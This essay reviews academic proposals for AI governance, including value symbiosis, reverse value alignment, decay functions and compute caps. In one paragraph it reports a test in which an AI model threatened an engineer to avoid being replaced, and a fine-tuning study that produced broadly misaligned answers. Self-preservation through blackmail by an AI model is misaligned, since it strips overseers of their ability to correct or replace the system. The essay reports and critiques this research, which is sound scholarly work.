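In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher Xia Yonghong develops an alternative to alignment. Xia argues that one-way alignment is impossible because much of what people value is never written down. A nurse, for example, shows patience and sympathy in small hand movements that no text fully records. Xia also considers one-way alignment undesirable. People disagree about morality even within one society and period, so engineers who align a machine with "human values" will probably strengthen the values that already dominate and the power of whoever operates the machine.

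The second point is a good argument against giving a machine one complete morality, but a weaker argument against more modest aims. Catholics and atheists, who disagree about a great deal, can still agree that a machine shouldn't deceive its users or stop them from switching it off.

Xia proposes replacing alignment with "value symbiosis", which has two principles. The first is mutual benefit, meaning that humans and machines each treat the other's flourishing as a condition of their own. Designers could bring this about by giving machines a separate niche, so that they don't compete with people, or skills that complement people's. The second is mutual recognition, meaning that each side values the other for its own sake and not only as a tool.

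A standard ecological model, which Xia does not use, shows the conditions for mutual benefit. Let x be how well people are doing and y how well machines are doing, with each settling at 1 if the other has no effect on it. Suppose dx/dt = x(1 − x + ay) and dy/dt = y(1 − y + bx), where a is the effect of machines on people and b is the effect of people on machines. Setting both rates to zero gives x = (1 + a)/(1 − ab) and y = (1 + b)/(1 − ab), as long as ab is less than one.

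| | Machines help people (a = 0.5) | Machines harm people (a = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines benefit from people (b = 0.5) | people 2, machines 2 | people 0.4, machines 1.2 |
| Machines gain nothing from people (b = 0) | people 1.5, machines 1 | people 0.5, machines 1 |

Machines that turn against people drop from 2 to 1.2 in the upper row but lose nothing in the lower row. Machines now depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs, but further automation would reduce b, so mutual benefit is least secure with the superintelligent machines that Xia has in mind. Where such partnerships last in nature, one partner can often punish the other, and an off switch would let people do the same to AI. Soybean plants, for example, feed the bacteria in their roots in return for nitrogen, and cut the oxygen supply to those that stop delivering it.

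Mutual recognition would require solving the alignment problem, though for fewer values. People could decide to value machines for their own sake, but someone would have to work out how to make machines value people and how to check that they do.

Xia might answer that symbiosis belongs to a later stage. The paper describes a spiral of innovation and risk in which limited AI raises the problem of alignment, solving that takes superintelligence, superintelligence raises the problem of symbiosis, and solving that may bring new dangers, such as the decline of human beings. This is a plausible forecast but an alarming plan, because it means building superintelligence to fix a less dangerous kind of AI.

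### Equal subjects with an expiry date

Sun and Wang's *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm* (2026) draws on Xia and is much closer to engineering. They fear "reverse value alignment", in which people gradually adjust their values to AI. First, companies market opaque systems as already aligned. Users then learn to phrase their questions, and eventually their thoughts, in ways that suit the software. Finally, whatever a machine can compute takes priority over whatever it can't. Sun and Wang compare this to Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master comes to depend on the slave. They have found a real gap in the usual picture of alignment, since a system that had shaped its users' values would match them very well and could pass an alignment test.

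Sun and Wang's evidence that AI is becoming a rival subject is shakier. They cite a 2025 experiment as showing that fine-tuning on code can cause an all-round moral collapse. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and it then gave disturbing answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, which is worrying but well short of collapse. Sun and Wang also cite an Anthropic model that threatened an engineer to avoid being replaced, and they infer that AI has begun to put itself on the same level as humans. Anthropic had invented the scenario and designed it to leave the model few other options. The test shows that such a model can resort to blackmail, but it reveals little about how the model sees itself.

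The proposed remedy is to treat humans and AI as two subjects of equal standing, give AI a body so that it can learn values more as people do, and make its life finite with a "decay function" that would weaken each system until it stopped working. Designers would also limit AI's abilities, cap its size, computing power and use of data, and monitor its influence on society.

If a decay function halved a system's permitted computing power every year, anyone who had copied the model on its first day could still run the copy at full power, because software doesn't age as bodies do. The function works only if somebody controls the copies and the computers. Caps on computing power are easier to enforce because large data centres are hard to hide. The EU's AI Act already uses a computing threshold, presuming that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

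So a plan for coexistence consists largely of controls that people impose on machines. Sun and Wang partly concede this when they say that the equality exists only at the level of ideas and that its purpose is to protect human safety and welfare. If one party sets the other's lifespan, abilities and resources, the two are not equals. The controls may still be sensible, because a government can give machines a higher standing later if good evidence of their interests turns up, but may be unable to withdraw equal status once it has granted it. Starting with control may still wrong the machines in the meantime.

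Sun and Wang also want institutions to treat AI as a party that can bear responsibility and face sanctions, so that someone always answers for a harm. But this could leave no one answering for it, because an AI system, unlike a company, owns nothing with which to pay a fine, and its maker might be glad to let it take the blame.

*走出人类世* (*Exiting the Anthropocene*) offers a gentler comparison, based on the theorist Donna Haraway's idea of "companion species". It treats AI as a new species, neither an imitation human nor an object, that depends on people, benefits them and competes with them. Haraway's best-known example is the dog. Dogs and people shaped each other, but people also spent thousands of years breeding dogs to be safe to live with, and still use leashes to control them.

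### Which humans

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The word "humans" covers over eight billion people, nearly all of whom control no important AI system. Ye predicted at the 2023 conference that AI would leave international politics to the major powers, and that other countries might struggle to find a place.

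Cugurullo, who blames a powerful few rather than runaway machines, would have the public participate in value alignment. Citizens could guide the development of AI or prevent it from the outset. The power to prevent is more radical, because people who supervise a finished system have no say in whether it should have been built. It would also be hard to use, since citizens of one country can't vote on what a company builds in another. But without some such power, a few hundred officials and executives in two countries could satisfy a treaty that requires "humans" to keep control, while everyone else had no more say than before.
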